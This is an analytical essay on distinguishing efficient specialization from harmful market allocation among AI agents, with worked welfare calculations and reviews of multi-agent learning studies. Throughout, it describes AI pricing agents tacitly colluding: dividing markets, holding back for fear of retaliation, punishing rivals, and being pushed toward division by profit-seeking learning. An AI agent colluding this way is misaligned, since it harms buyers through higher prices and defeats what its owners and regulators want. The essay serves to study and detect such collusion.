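# Telling Efficient Specialization from Harmful Market Allocation Among AI Agents

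## What is the difference between specialization and market allocation?

Companies have begun to hand commercial decisions to AI agents, programs that set prices, place bids, trade, or choose how much of a product to offer without asking a person each time. Many of these agents face the same rivals repeatedly, and agents that do so often end up dividing products, regions or customers between them. Specialization is the neutral, general term for agents doing different tasks or serving different products or places, whatever the reason. Sometimes agents specialize because each is doing what it can do at low cost, and buyers benefit. Sometimes the division is market allocation, in which rivals leave products, territories or customers to one another to avoid competing for them.

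Human firms have long both specialized and allocated markets. A baker and a fishmonger sell different goods without colluding. By contrast, in 2025 the European Commission fined two food-delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, a combined €329 million for a cartel in which they allocated geographic markets, agreed not to poach each other's staff and exchanged sensitive information. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recount that case in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, where they ask which remedies for human cartels would carry over to AI. They list the "boundary problem" of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion as one of the open difficulties. They doubt that any universal threshold will solve it, and suggest that each domain may need its own baseline for competitive behaviour.

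Mistaking specialization for market allocation can condemn an arrangement that was saving money, because the FTC, a US agency that enforces competition law, counts dividing markets among the acts that are almost always illegal. Missing real market allocation leaves buyers paying a cartel's prices. Enforcers are already thinking about AI agents. At a conference in Vienna on 2 December 2026, Natalie Harsdorf, the head of Austria's competition authority, said price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms was already an issue in the United States, according to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026).

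### Two agents and two products

In a simple example, two agents at first both sell products A and B. Agent 1 can make a unit of A for 40 and a unit of B for 50, while Agent 2 can make a unit of A for 50 and a unit of B for 40. Later, Agent 1 stops selling B, Agent 2 stops selling A, and the split lasts.

The innocent explanation for the split is comparative advantage. An agent has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of the other task to do it than the other agent would, even if it is the slower of the two at both. Suppose one agent needs 2 minutes for a translation and 3 for a summary, while a slower one needs 6 and 4. The fast agent gives up one and a half translations for each summary it writes, while the slow agent gives up only two thirds of one. If the slow agent takes over a summary, the pair produces the same number of summaries and 0.83 more translations. The case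 of A and B is simpler because each can make one of the products at a lower cost than the other agent, so if each specializes in that product, the lower-cost agent makes every unit.

Under market allocation, Agent 1 could still profit by selling some B, even at a cost of 50, but it holds back because it expects Agent 2 to respond by entering A. The costs are the same as under specialization, and an observer who sees only who sold what cannot tell the two cases apart.

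### What counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines AI collusion most broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It also lists miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together. In collusion, agents succeed in cooperating where somebody wanted them to compete. Markets are the paper's standard example.

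That definition is broad. It does not require a broken law or intent, which is hard to ascribe to a basic trading algorithm. It also covers agents that never had a reason to compete, if they jointly do something people did not want. Because it is so broad, applying it depends on what counts as "unwanted", and the buyers of A, the owners of the agents and a regulator may not want the same things.

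Explicit collusion restrains competition through a communicated agreement. In tacit collusion, the parties hold back without such an agreement because each expects retaliation if it competes. Agent 1 staying out of B for fear of what Agent 2 would do in A is a clear example. Hammond and colleagues warn that this traditional distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI agents, which can communicate very differently from humans.

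Economists tend to want a more specific definition than "unwanted". In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a rival for keeping to a supracompetitive outcome (one with prices above what firms would charge without coordinating) and punish it for departing. High prices alone are not collusion, since a government price floor can also produce them. He applies the same logic to exclusive territories. If a firm stays in its own territory, its rival rewards it by staying out, and if it strays, the rival punishes it by entering its territory or taking its customers.

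Other definitions of collusion are based on harm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews one under which agents collude if they act for their joint benefit at a victim's expense. It then proposes its own, which depends on what the platform's operator considers harmful and requires some communication, explicit or implicit.

The two approaches disagree about agents that keep prices high out of habit or because they misjudge their market. Buyers pay too much, but no agent would punish a rival for cutting its price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, side with Harrington. They trained pairs of pricing agents that reached the same prices and profits, but only some of the pairs would have punished a price cut. The distinction makes no difference to buyers, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because breaking up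 an enforced cartel is different from correcting an agent's mistake.

### One product, with numbers

Figures make it easier to see where the two readings come apart. The market below comes from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, who had pairs of language models run competing firms in it. For each product

price = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the number of units that the two sellers together bring to market. Neither product affects the other's price, and the costs mirror each other, so it is enough to follow A. (The experiment also capped each firm's output, which the example leaves out.)

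Start with both agents selling A. In Cournot competition sellers choose quantities and the total sets the price. Write q₁ for the quantity of the cheaper agent, whose unit cost is 40, and q₂ for that of the dearer one, whose unit cost is 50. The cheaper agent's profit is

(100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁.

Selling one more unit brings in the going price but lowers the price of every unit by a half. Balancing those two effects gives the cheaper agent's best quantity for any choice by its rival, and the same steps give the rival's:

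q₁ = 60 − q₂/2 and q₂ = 50 − q₁/2.

Only one pair of quantities, about 46.7 and 26.7, satisfies both equations. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own quantity. Together the agents sell 73.3 units at a price of 63.3.

Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they pay. With straight-line demand, it is the area of a triangle, ½ × (100 − 63.3) × 73.3, or 1,344. The agents earn profits of 1,089 and 356, so total welfare, which is consumer surplus plus profits, is 2,789.

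Lin and colleagues use this equilibrium to represent a market without collusion, which is reasonable for agents that choose quantities. The market is still not ideal, because the higher-cost agent makes 26.7 units at 50 each that the other could have made at 40, which wastes 267. Specialization could therefore reduce costs, but it may also bring harm.

Suppose the higher-cost agent stays out of A, and the lower-cost agent knows it will not come back. Setting q₂ to zero in the first equation gives an output of 60 units, and the price rises to 70. Consumer surplus falls to 900, profit rises to 1,800, and total welfare is 2,700. The split saves the 267 in extra production costs, but it also removes 13.3 units that buyers valued at 63 to 70 and that would have cost only 40 each to make, a loss of 356. On net, total welfare falls by 89, about 3%, and buyers lose a third of their surplus.

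Finally, suppose the cheaper agent serves A alone but faces an entry threat, meaning that an absent rival could enter if the price rises. The rival can make A for 50, so the seller has to keep its price just under 50. It sells about 100 units. Consumer surplus is about 2,500, profit about 1,000, and total welfare about 3,500.

| Product A, unit costs 40 and 50 | Price | Units | Consumer surplus | Profits | Total welfare | HHI |
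|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents sell (Cournot) | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1,344 | 1,444 | 2,789 | 0.54 |
| Cheaper agent alone, monopoly price | 70 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1 |
| Cheaper agent alone, live entry threat | just under 50 | about 100 | about 2,500 | about 1,000 | about 3,500 | 1 |

The idea that a lone seller can behave like a competitive one goes back to work presented in Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982). Suppose a newcomer can enter on equal terms and leave without losing what it spent. Whenever the seller earns more than the normal rate of profit, the newcomer can undercut it, collect its gains before prices change, and leave, which Baumol calls hit-and-run entry. In his strict version, the newcomer has no cost disadvantage, so the lone seller's excess profit drops to zero. In the market for A, the newcomer pays 10 more per unit, so the seller can keep a margin of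 up to 10.

This argument depends heavily on the rival being able to profit before prices change. A seller confident of being alone would go back to 60 units, and if it could expand as soon as a rival appeared, the rival would earn little and might never enter. Pricing software can react very fast. Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. But the same price can arise under less fragile conditions, without hit-and-run entry. If the two agents post prices for identical goods and buyers always take the cheaper offer, the agent with costs of 40 wins every sale at just under 50.

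### Why market shares cannot separate the cases

The last column of the table shows the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. With shares of 64% and 36% it is 0.54, and when one seller has the whole market it is 1. Lin and colleagues note that a market is usually called highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.25. Any market with two sellers exceeds that threshold, since even an equal split gives 0.5.

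The HHI is 1 in both rows where the cheaper agent sells alone, but the price differs by 20 and consumer surplus by 1,600 between them.

This matters in practice because researchers do grade agents on market shares. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the same market and sorts runs into five tiers of collusion, based on the HHI and the degree to which each firm concentrates on one product, each relative to its Cournot level. An HHI more than 80% above that level is enough for the top tier, "Severe". A complete split has an HHI of 1, which is 86% above the Cournot level of 0.54, so it lands in the top tier whether the price is 70 or just under 50, where buyers do almost twice as well as under Cournot competition. The second measure doesn't distinguish these cases either, because an agent that sells only A is fully specialized whether it sells 60 units or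 100. Both are sound measures of how far a market has divided, but they cannot show whether the division hurts anyone.

What differs between the two rows is whether the absent rival still restrains the price.

Looking at the price as well helps an observer tell specialization from market allocation, but it is not enough. In the earlier example of a split at a price of 70, if the agent not selling A could make it for 50, it is passing up profitable sales. If its cost were 75, it would have nothing to gain from selling A, and the lower-cost agent would charge 70 without even a tacit understanding between them. Price, quantity and HHI are the same in both cases, so the observer also needs to know the cost of the agent that is not selling.

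The agents earn more without this restraint. Each one earns a total of 1,444 per round from both products under Cournot competition, about 1,000 when its rival poses a live threat of entering the market for its own product, and 1,800 when each stays out of the other's market. An agent can earn 1,800 only if its rival stays away from a product that the rival could sell profitably. A program that learns by trial and error, repeating whatever raises its profit, is therefore under steady pressure to divide the market, even if nobody instructs it to collude.

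### The same split with equal costs

Now suppose both agents can make A for 50. Under Cournot competition, each sells 33.3 units, the price is 66.7, consumer surplus is 1,111 and total welfare is 2,222. If instead one agent takes A, the other takes B and both charge the monopoly price, A sells for 75, consumer surplus falls to 625 and total welfare falls to 1,875.

In this case, every unit costs 50 whichever agent makes it, so moving production from one agent to the other saves nothing to offset the loss to buyers, who get 16.7 fewer units. Each agent earns 1,250 a round over the two products, up from 1,111. This is the clearest example here of a division that benefits only the agents, and its HHI is again 1.

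In a real market, a split can be efficient even when unit costs are equal, because serving a product may carry a fixed cost, for equipment, data or training, and a split avoids paying it twice. In this example, a fixed cost above 347 per product per round would make the split raise total welfare, though buyers would still pay 75.

### Three questions

Three questions come up again in almost every case where agents have divided a market.

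Checking whether the split follows real cost differences requires knowing each agent's cost for the product it does not sell, and sales records do not contain that cost.

The test is whether an independent rival would stay out of the market. This depends on how much the absent agent could earn by entering, after the present seller responded as it ordinarily would, and on whether the agent stays out only because it fears retaliation in other markets.

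The difference depends on whether the buyers of A and B, and any newcomer that might have wanted to sell to them, gain or lose. The agents' own profits don't show this, because those profits go up in the monopoly split whether or not the split saves anything.

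## Who has to gain for a division to count as efficient?

When the two agents' unit costs were 40 and 50, the split at the monopoly price hurt buyers and slightly reduced total welfare, so it was inefficient whether we counted only buyers' gains or everyone's. The choice matters when the cost gap is wider. Suppose a unit of A costs the higher-cost agent 60 to make and still costs the other 40.

| Product A, unit costs 40 and 60 | Price | Units | Consumer surplus | Profits | Total welfare |
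|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents sell (Cournot) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 1,511 | 2,622 |
| Cheaper agent alone, monopoly price | 70 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Cheaper agent alone, live entry threat | just under 60 | about 80 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | about 3,200 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises total welfare by 78 and costs buyers 211.

The split passes under a total welfare standard, where it doesn't matter who ends up with the money, because sellers gain 289, which is more than buyers lose. The usual reason for disregarding distribution, given by Williamson (1968) in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, is that competition law is better at getting resources to their best use than at distributing income, which is more the job of taxes and transfers.

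Under a consumer welfare standard, the split fails, because a cost saving counts only as far as it reaches buyers. People who hold this view see competition law as a protection against sellers using market power to take buyers' money, so it makes little sense to them to enter the takings as a benefit. The agents could hand buyers 211 and still be 78 better off, but nothing makes them do it. EU law leans the same way when it requires that consumers get a fair share of an agreement's benefits. (The label can mislead, since some American writers have used "consumer welfare" to mean the total.)

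Others want the law to protect the competitive process, meaning rivals' freedom and incentive to compete and newcomers' chance to enter. Williamson quotes two of them, Blake and Jones, who argue that "maintaining a system of self-policing markets" requires rejecting every efficiency claim made for conduct that confers excessive market power. He also quotes the US Supreme Court, which held in a case about Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox that Congress had "struck the balance in favor of protecting competition". On this view, the price of 70 is acceptable if the rival stays out because its own cost is 75, but if it stays out through an understanding, the split is objectionable whatever it saves.

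Many people who want to protect competition see it as the way to achieve efficiency. Kolasky and Dick, in *The Merger Guidelines and the Integration of Efficiencies into Antitrust Review*, describe a widening consensus on this among countries with competition laws. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust a calculation like the one in the table when a court has to make it from the parties' own figures. Williamson replies that no one can avoid the calculation, because a court that refuses to weigh savings against higher prices has in effect assumed that the savings are never large enough.

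### Savings against higher prices

Williamson was writing about mergers, but his trade-off applies to any combination that lowers costs and raises prices. The lower cost applies to every unit that the firms still sell. On those same units, the higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers, which leaves the total unchanged. The loss to the total comes from the sales that no longer happen. Total welfare rises if

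ΔAC/AC > (k/2) × η × (ΔP/P)²,

where ΔAC/AC is the proportional fall in average cost and ΔP/P the proportional rise in price. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and k is the ratio of price to average cost beforehand.

Suppose the price starts at cost, so that k is 1, and then rises by 20%. A cost reduction of 4% is enough to compensate if the elasticity is 2, and 2% is enough if it is 1. These numbers are small because the formula squares the price increase, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. Williamson concluded that a merger with real savings has to raise prices a great deal before it does net harm.

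That conclusion understates the loss in markets with few sellers. Williamson measures the loss as a triangle, half the price rise times the fall in sales, which is correct if the price started at cost. Cournot sellers already charge more than cost, so the loss also includes the original margin on each lost sale.

In the earlier example with costs of 40 and 50, the split lowers average cost from 43.6 to 40, which saves 218 on the 60 units still sold. The triangle is only 44, so the split easily passes Williamson's test. But total welfare falls by 89, because the triangle leaves out a margin of nearly 20 on each of the 13.3 lost units, or 263 in all.

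The exact range of cost gaps for which the standards disagree is easy to find. Let the cheaper agent's cost stay at 40 and let the other's be 40 + g. In the Cournot equilibrium they sell 40 + 2g/3 and 40 − 4g/3 units, and

consumer surplus = (40 − g/3)²

total welfare = 3,200 − 160g/3 + 11g²/9.

The monopoly split gives 900 and 2,700 whatever the gap, because the higher-cost agent makes nothing. Setting total welfare equal to 2,700 and clearing fractions gives

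11g² − 480g + 4,500 = (11g − 150)(g − 30) = 0,

so the two totals are equal at gaps of about 13.6 and 30. Between those values the split raises total welfare. Consumer surplus under Cournot competition is above 900 at every gap below 30, so buyers lose throughout the range. Below 13.6 the split fails both standards. From 30 upwards there is nothing to dispute, because the higher-cost agent could not profitably sell at 70 anyway.

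The saving on production happens to be the same, 267, at gaps of 10 and 20. But the output lost drops from 13.3 units to 6.7, because the weaker rival was holding the price down less. Even at the most favourable gap, about 22, the split adds only 82 to total welfare, or 3%.

With a gap of 20, the gain is so small that the split fails once a unit of money counts for more than about 1.37 times as much in buyers' hands as in sellers'. Williamson accepted that considering who gets the money would at least occasionally reverse a favourable verdict. In his model, with a 20% price rise and an elasticity of 2, the transfer from buyers to sellers is five times the lost-sales triangle, so giving that transfer even slight weight can sometimes matter a good deal.

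He also asks whether the firms would have achieved the savings without merging. In a growing market, a firm can often reach an efficient size by expanding. Suppose the yearly saving is twice the yearly loss, the loss is permanent, and future amounts are discounted at 10% a year. The merger is then worthwhile only if the firms would otherwise have needed more than about seven years to achieve the saving.

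The last row of the table shows the same thing for the two agents. If the cheaper agent wins the whole market by keeping its price just under 60, production costs fall just as they do in the monopoly split, and buyers gain 489 instead of losing 211. The saving comes from moving production to the cheaper agent, which does not require the rival to stop competing. Anyone defending the monopoly split therefore has to explain why competition could not have moved production in the same way. Williamson would put the burden of showing the savings on the firms, since they have the data.

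Williamson's calculation can include some of the arguments for protecting competition if it covers a long enough period. Firms that face little competition may let their costs rise and may innovate less. In his illustrative figures, a slowdown in productivity growth from 3% to 2% a year cancels an immediate cost saving of 10%, before counting any harm from higher prices. He thought there was too little evidence on such effects to give them a definite weight.

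### A cartel that gives the work to its cheapest member

Cartels, like competing firms, want to assign work efficiently, since at a given price every cost they avoid is profit. An efficient assignment of work is therefore not a reliable sign of competition.

A cartel that wants to use its lowest-cost member has to know which one that is, and members have a reason to lie because whoever claims the lowest cost gets the sales. Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell's "Optimal Collusion with Private Information" (2001) shows how a cartel can get around this problem. Their "Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks" (2004) extends the scheme to costs that tend to persist from one period to the next.

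In the model, two firms sell identical goods to buyers who will pay up to a fixed amount. Each period, each firm privately learns whether its cost is high or low and announces it to the other. Both then charge the most that buyers will pay. If only one firm announces a low cost, it serves the whole market. If the announcements match, the firms share the market, usually unequally, and the firm that has recently reported high costs gets the larger share.

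The repayment happens when both firms have the same cost, because shifting sales from one to the other then doesn't raise the cartel's costs. A firm that gave up sales earlier can be repaid with extra sales in these periods.

In one of Athey and Bagwell's examples, each firm's cost is 1 or 2 and buyers will pay up to 2.1. Suppose Firm 1 reports a high cost and Firm 2 a low one. Firm 2 serves everyone this period, and if both firms have low costs next period, Firm 1 serves everyone then. If Firm 1 had falsely reported a low cost, it would have gained at most 0.1, the margin of a high-cost firm that sells to the whole market. It would also have given up its claim to extra sales in the next low-cost tie, when the whole market is worth 1.1. Honesty is therefore more profitable, provided the firm cares enough about the future. A firm that undercuts the agreed price faces a different penalty, because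 prices are public and a cut sets off a price war.

In this example, a low-cost firm stays low-cost with probability 0.7, and a high-cost firm becomes low-cost with probability 0.5. Always using the lower-cost firm brings the long-run average cost down to 1.14, from 1.375 when the two firms share every sale equally. The cartel's joint profit rises from about 0.73 to 0.96 a period.

Under the cartel, buyers pay exactly what the good is worth to them, so their surplus is zero. The cartel is still fully efficient by the standard of total welfare, because everyone who wants the good gets it and the lowest-cost firm always makes it. This assumes that buyers take a fixed quantity at any price up to their limit. With the sloping demand for product A, the high price would also reduce sales.

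To run this scheme, though, the cartel has to keep track of who is owed what and treat members differently. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, study cartels that cannot do this, so any punishment falls on all members equally. Such a cartel can discourage false claims of low cost only if claiming low cost brings a lower price now or the risk of a price war later. If it always gives production to the lowest-cost member, it earns no more than it would under ordinary competition. Under a common assumption about how costs vary, patient firms do better with one rigid price and equal chances of a sale, even though higher-cost members then make some of the sales.

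Persistent costs cause a different problem. The firm that owes sales is likely to still be the cheaper one, so returning those sales means letting the more expensive firm produce. Athey and Bagwell give an example in which a firm keeps its cost level from one period to the next with probability 0.9. The cheaper firm takes the market in one period and returns sales in the next. Average cost is 1.41, not much below the 1.5 under equal sharing and well above the 1.25 if the cheapest firm always produced. If costs never change, patient firms may do best by sharing the market equally at the top price.

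A cartel can therefore produce efficiently while its members' market shares shift, or inefficiently while those shares stay fixed. Athey and colleagues suggest that fixed shares, the simpler arrangement, may suit tacit collusion, while shifting shares are most plausible among a few well-organized conspirators who talk to each other. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) drew on about 20 European Commission decisions and found that some cartels compensated members through buy-backs, in which a member that had sold too much bought from one that had sold too little.

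The two agents dividing A and B would not need to track what they owe each other. Each gets a monopoly in one product in return for staying out of the other, and both concessions happen at the same time. Permanent cost differences, which spoil the one-product scheme, make this exchange easier to sustain.

A shift in production towards the lower-cost seller also does little to distinguish efficient specialization from collusion. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), which studies how self-learning algorithms with unequal costs share the profits of potential collusion, reports that the more efficient firm produces more as the cost gap widens. But the lower-cost agent's output under Cournot competition, 40 + 2g/3, also rises with the gap, so an observer would see the same tendency whether or not the agents were colluding.

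### Teams without customers

Some groups of agents sell nothing. Suppose a company uses the two agents from the earlier translation example to work on its own documents. The fast agent takes 2 minutes for a translation and 3 for a summary, while the slow one takes 6 and 4. There is no buyer to overcharge, so the natural measure of efficiency is how much work the two agents complete.

A division of labor can still be inefficient even if it is completely specialized and restricts no competition. If the fast agent only writes summaries and the slow one only translates, they produce 20 summaries and 10 translations in an hour. If instead the slow agent only writes summaries, and the fast one writes the remaining five and spends the rest of the hour translating, they produce the same 20 summaries and 22.5 translations. The first arrangement yields less than half as many translations as the second.

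Output is not a sufficient measure when the division changes the harm to people outside the team. Williamson's calculation has the same limit, because he assumes that the firms' costs are also society's costs. Suppose a translation is worth 6 to the company. Moving one summary to the slow agent frees time for 0.83 more translations, a gain of about 5. If the slow agent's summaries contain more errors, and the extra errors in each summary do 7 worth of harm to outside readers, the move does net harm even though the team's output rises. If the fast agent's summaries would have contained the same errors, the move is still worthwhile, because only the change in harm to outsiders counts.

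If the company begins selling the team's translations, it may raise its profit by producing fewer of them, so the buyers' losses must then be counted too. An outside agent that could do the work for less but has no way to compete for it may also lose.

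## Why do learning agents specialize, and is it always efficient?

In the translation example, a manager could have given the two agents the wrong tasks by mistake. Agents that learn by trial and error can arrive at an equally wasteful division on their own. Most of the evidence comes from cooperative tasks, where all the agents share one reward and there are no buyers. Whether a division is efficient is a simpler question there than in a market, because a bad division lowers the team's own score.

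### How roles form without labels

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, each by trial and error on rewards. Suppose two agents run a kitchen that makes onion soup, and both start out almost identical. Early in training, one happens to add onions to the pot a little more often. The other then finds the pot full more often than empty, so it earns more by serving soup than by adding onions. The more it serves, the more the first agent earns by adding onions. This feedback turns a small chance difference into two specialized roles that nobody assigned.

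In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) describe how accidental specialization arises among their agents, small language models that share a base model but each have their own trainable weights. Random starting weights make the agents slightly different, and training then amplifies whichever behaviour first beats the average of a batch of trial games. When all the agents shared one set of trainable weights, the training updates for different roles cancelled out and every agent ended up behaving alike.

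Agents can settle into roles this way even when the pair would do better as generalists, with each agent doing the whole job. Once one agent always serves, its partner gains little from learning to serve, and if either agent stops doing its own part, no soup is served. The division can then be a Nash equilibrium without being efficient.

### Measuring how much two agents differ

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, measure specialization with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the share of its actions that each agent devotes to each task. Call the two agents' shares P₁ and P₂, and let M be their average. Then

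JSD = ½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁/M) + ½ Σ P₂ log₂(P₂/M),

where the sums run over the tasks. The result is 0 if the agents divide their effort in the same proportions and 1 if they have no task in common. From 0.5 upwards, a pair counts as specialists.

That is a high cut-off. With two tasks, if one agent spends three quarters of its actions on the first and the other spends three quarters on the second, the JSD is only 0.19. To reach 0.5, each has to spend about 89% of its actions on its own task.

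A worse division of labor can have a higher JSD. In the translation example, the wasteful arrangement has a JSD of 1, while the better one has a JSD of only 0.63 (counting each document as one action) because its fast agent both translates and summarizes. The measure also compares proportions rather than amounts. If one cook makes ten soups from start to finish while its partner makes one, their JSD is 0, even though the partner is nearly idle.

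### When a second generalist adds little

Mieczkowski and colleagues wanted to predict when agents will specialize, and they took their idea from computing. Amdahl's law gives the gain from running a program on several processors. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The part that can't run in parallel soon dominates. If it makes up half the work, even unlimited processors can only double the speed.

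For a team of agents, the job consists of subtasks. Subtask i takes a share f(i) of the total time and has room for Bᵢ agents at once. Adding an Nth agent speeds up that subtask by

sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ),

and the parallelizability of the whole job is

S = 1 / Σ (f(i)/sᵢ).

With two agents, sᵢ is 2 where both can work at once and 1 where only one can. Space can be limited by too few workstations or by a narrow passage to them. Mieczkowski and colleagues measure narrowness by how many of the shortest paths through the kitchen share the same stretch of floor. Their formula is imprecise here because it takes the smaller of a congestion score and a count of how many agents fit, even though the congestion score rises as space shrinks. The example below treats a narrow passage as having space for one agent.

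Take a kitchen that makes one-onion soup. Cooking takes 10 steps, as in the paper, and the walking distances are invented.

| Subtask | Steps | Share of time | Speed-up with one pot | Speed-up with two pots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry onion to pot | 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Cook | 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Carry bowl to pot | 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Carry soup to serving counter | 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |

With one pot,

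S = 1 / (0.20/2 + 0.50/1 + 0.15/2 + 0.15/2) = 1/0.75 = 1.33,

so a second generalist makes the kitchen only a third faster. With two pots S is 2, and each cook can work as if alone. If there is one pot and the route from the onions is also too narrow for two, S drops to 1/0.85, or 1.18. The prediction is that agents will specialize more as S falls.

The formula does not calculate how fast specialists would be, though. A pot that cooks for 10 steps can produce at most one soup every 10 steps, twice the rate of a lone cook who takes 20 steps per soup. Two specialists can come close to that limit if one has the next onion ready while the other brings bowls and serves. But two generalists who take turns can come just as close, because one can serve its soup and fetch a new onion while the other's soup is cooking. In this kitchen, a low S rules out only generalist teams whose cooks each work through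 the recipe as if alone. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who switch roles and cases where both kinds of team do equally well.

### Results from 3,200 kitchens

They tested the prediction in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents earn a shared reward by delivering soups. The first experiment covered 3,200 versions of the kitchen, with different layouts, workstations and recipes. They trained a pair of agents in each version from five random starts and kept the run with the highest reward for analysis. About 75% of the pairs were specialists, and nearly half had a JSD above 0.9.

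Pairs specialized more where two agents would get in each other's way. The average JSD was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, and it rose from 0.61 in the least congested kitchens to 0.86 in the most congested. More bowls or serving counters made no clear difference. The correlation between parallelizability and specialization averaged −0.49 across 14 layouts, ranging from −0.24 to −0.70. Using S to sort pairs into specialists and generalists was right 74% of the time, about as often as calling every pair specialists would have been.

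Kitchen size confounded the result, since pairs in larger kitchens specialized more even when the bottlenecks were the same. The second experiment therefore fixed the kitchen at five squares by five and varied only the dividers, number of pots, workstation placement and recipe. The share of specialists fell to 58%, the correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the sorting reached 90.9% accuracy on cases held back for testing. The correlation is stronger evidence than the accuracy, because the published accuracy and precision are exactly what one error in 11 cases would give, so the test set may have been tiny.

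Together, the two experiments are good evidence that bottlenecks lead learning agents to take separate roles. They don't show that this specialization was efficient, because neither experiment compared specialists with generalists in the same kitchen. Kitchens with one pot had more specialists and lower rewards than kitchens with two, but the missing pot could explain the lower rewards, since it would slow down any team.

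### Specialists who had trouble learning

The third experiment comes closest to testing efficiency. Mieczkowski and colleagues made the best strategy harder to learn without changing it, by adding empty space around the kitchen in seven sizes. In one condition the agents had more floor to explore as the kitchen grew, and in the other they did not. They report that the best strategy for three-onion soup has a JSD of 0.

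| Kitchen, three-onion soup | Average JSD | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| Largest, more floor to explore | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| Largest, same floor to explore | 0.71 | 6.5 |

The pairs in the largest kitchens were more specialized and earned about half as much. In two of the ten runs with more floor to explore, the agents did nothing useful. Even if those two runs earned zero, the other eight averaged only about 8.4.

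A likely reason is that a generalist has to learn every step from onion to serving counter, and a bigger kitchen makes each step harder to discover by chance. A specialist can start earning rewards after learning half the steps if its partner learns the other half. Mieczkowski and colleagues call specialization a locally optimal solution for agents that have difficulty exploring, meaning that no small change would improve on it but a larger one would.

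The results only partly fit that explanation. Specialization rose with kitchen size when larger kitchens also had more floor to explore (a correlation of 0.75 across the seven sizes, only just statistically significant). When the floor to explore was held constant, there was no such trend, although the paper's main text says that agents specialized more there too. The effect on output also differed by recipe. For one-onion soup, as the kitchen and the floor to explore grew, average JSD rose from 0.75 in the smallest kitchen to 1 in the largest, while reward barely changed, from 24.8 to 24.3. In the other recipe, the specialists that emerged from hard learning lost half the output.

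In the example of products A and B, Agent 1 may also stay out of B because it never learned to sell it, even if it has no cost disadvantage and expects no retaliation.

### Different roles in newer experiments

Two agents can also behave differently because one works while the other mostly waits. Mao and Perrault trained two agents in a kitchen where each could reach everything it needed to make soup. One loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also handled the later steps. The other waited in 72% of its choices, and they never passed each other anything. A measure that counted waiting as a task would rate this pair as highly specialized.

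Each agent could do the whole job alone, one delivering four soups and the other two. Five separately trained pairs averaged 6.2, so the second agent probably contributed something when it wasn't waiting. But the solo runs are only a partial baseline for generalists, since two good generalists working side by side might have delivered more. A pair with shared weights, whose members behaved alike, delivered about two soups, which mainly shows that such a pair was hard to train.

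In another kitchen, one side had the onions and the other had the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, and each agent alone delivered none. Because neither agent can do the whole task alone, the division of labor is plainly useful, and no baseline of independent generalists is possible.

Mao and Perrault also found roles in Cleanup, a game in which seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples regrow only while the river is fairly clean, and cleaning earns nothing directly. Without role labels, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners who ate nothing, and one hardly moved. The team gathered about 93 apples a game, against 0.1 for agents with shared weights. A fairer comparison is a team whose agents also had their own weights but wrote out their commands instead of choosing from a menu. All seven ate, the main eater changed from game to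 game, and the team averaged 60 apples, with very large variation. The specialists did better, but the two teams also differed in how they gave commands, and the role assignments come from a single training run.

A stable division can be even harder to interpret. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 language-model agents that divided their labour among three goods for 30 rounds. Their "lock-in" score reached 0.972 when everyone started with equal skills and 0.985 when each group started out better at a different good. The paper describes the score as how closely an agent's division of labour matches the distribution of its skills, with 1 meaning identical proportions. (A formula in the appendix uses the agent's preferences instead of its labour.) By that description, an agent with equal skills that spends a third of its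 time on each good would score 1 without specializing.

Agents in the village also become more skilled at whatever they keep doing. An agent that starts with a skill of 2 in each good and makes only one of them would go from 0.58 to 0.996 in 30 rounds, whether or not anyone needed that good. Ji and colleagues compared their agents with simpler ones that lacked the emotion and moral-judgement modules, and the simpler agents locked in about as strongly. But the simpler agents were not a team of generalists, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether dividing the labour raised output.

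Competition can produce specialists too. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) had eight learners make predictions in fields such as cryptocurrency, weather and city traffic. Conditions in each field switched between four or six regimes, such as rising and falling markets, and each learner chose among five prediction methods. After every round, only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs. A learner that won early in one regime therefore got better at it and tended to win there again, which left the others to win in other regimes.

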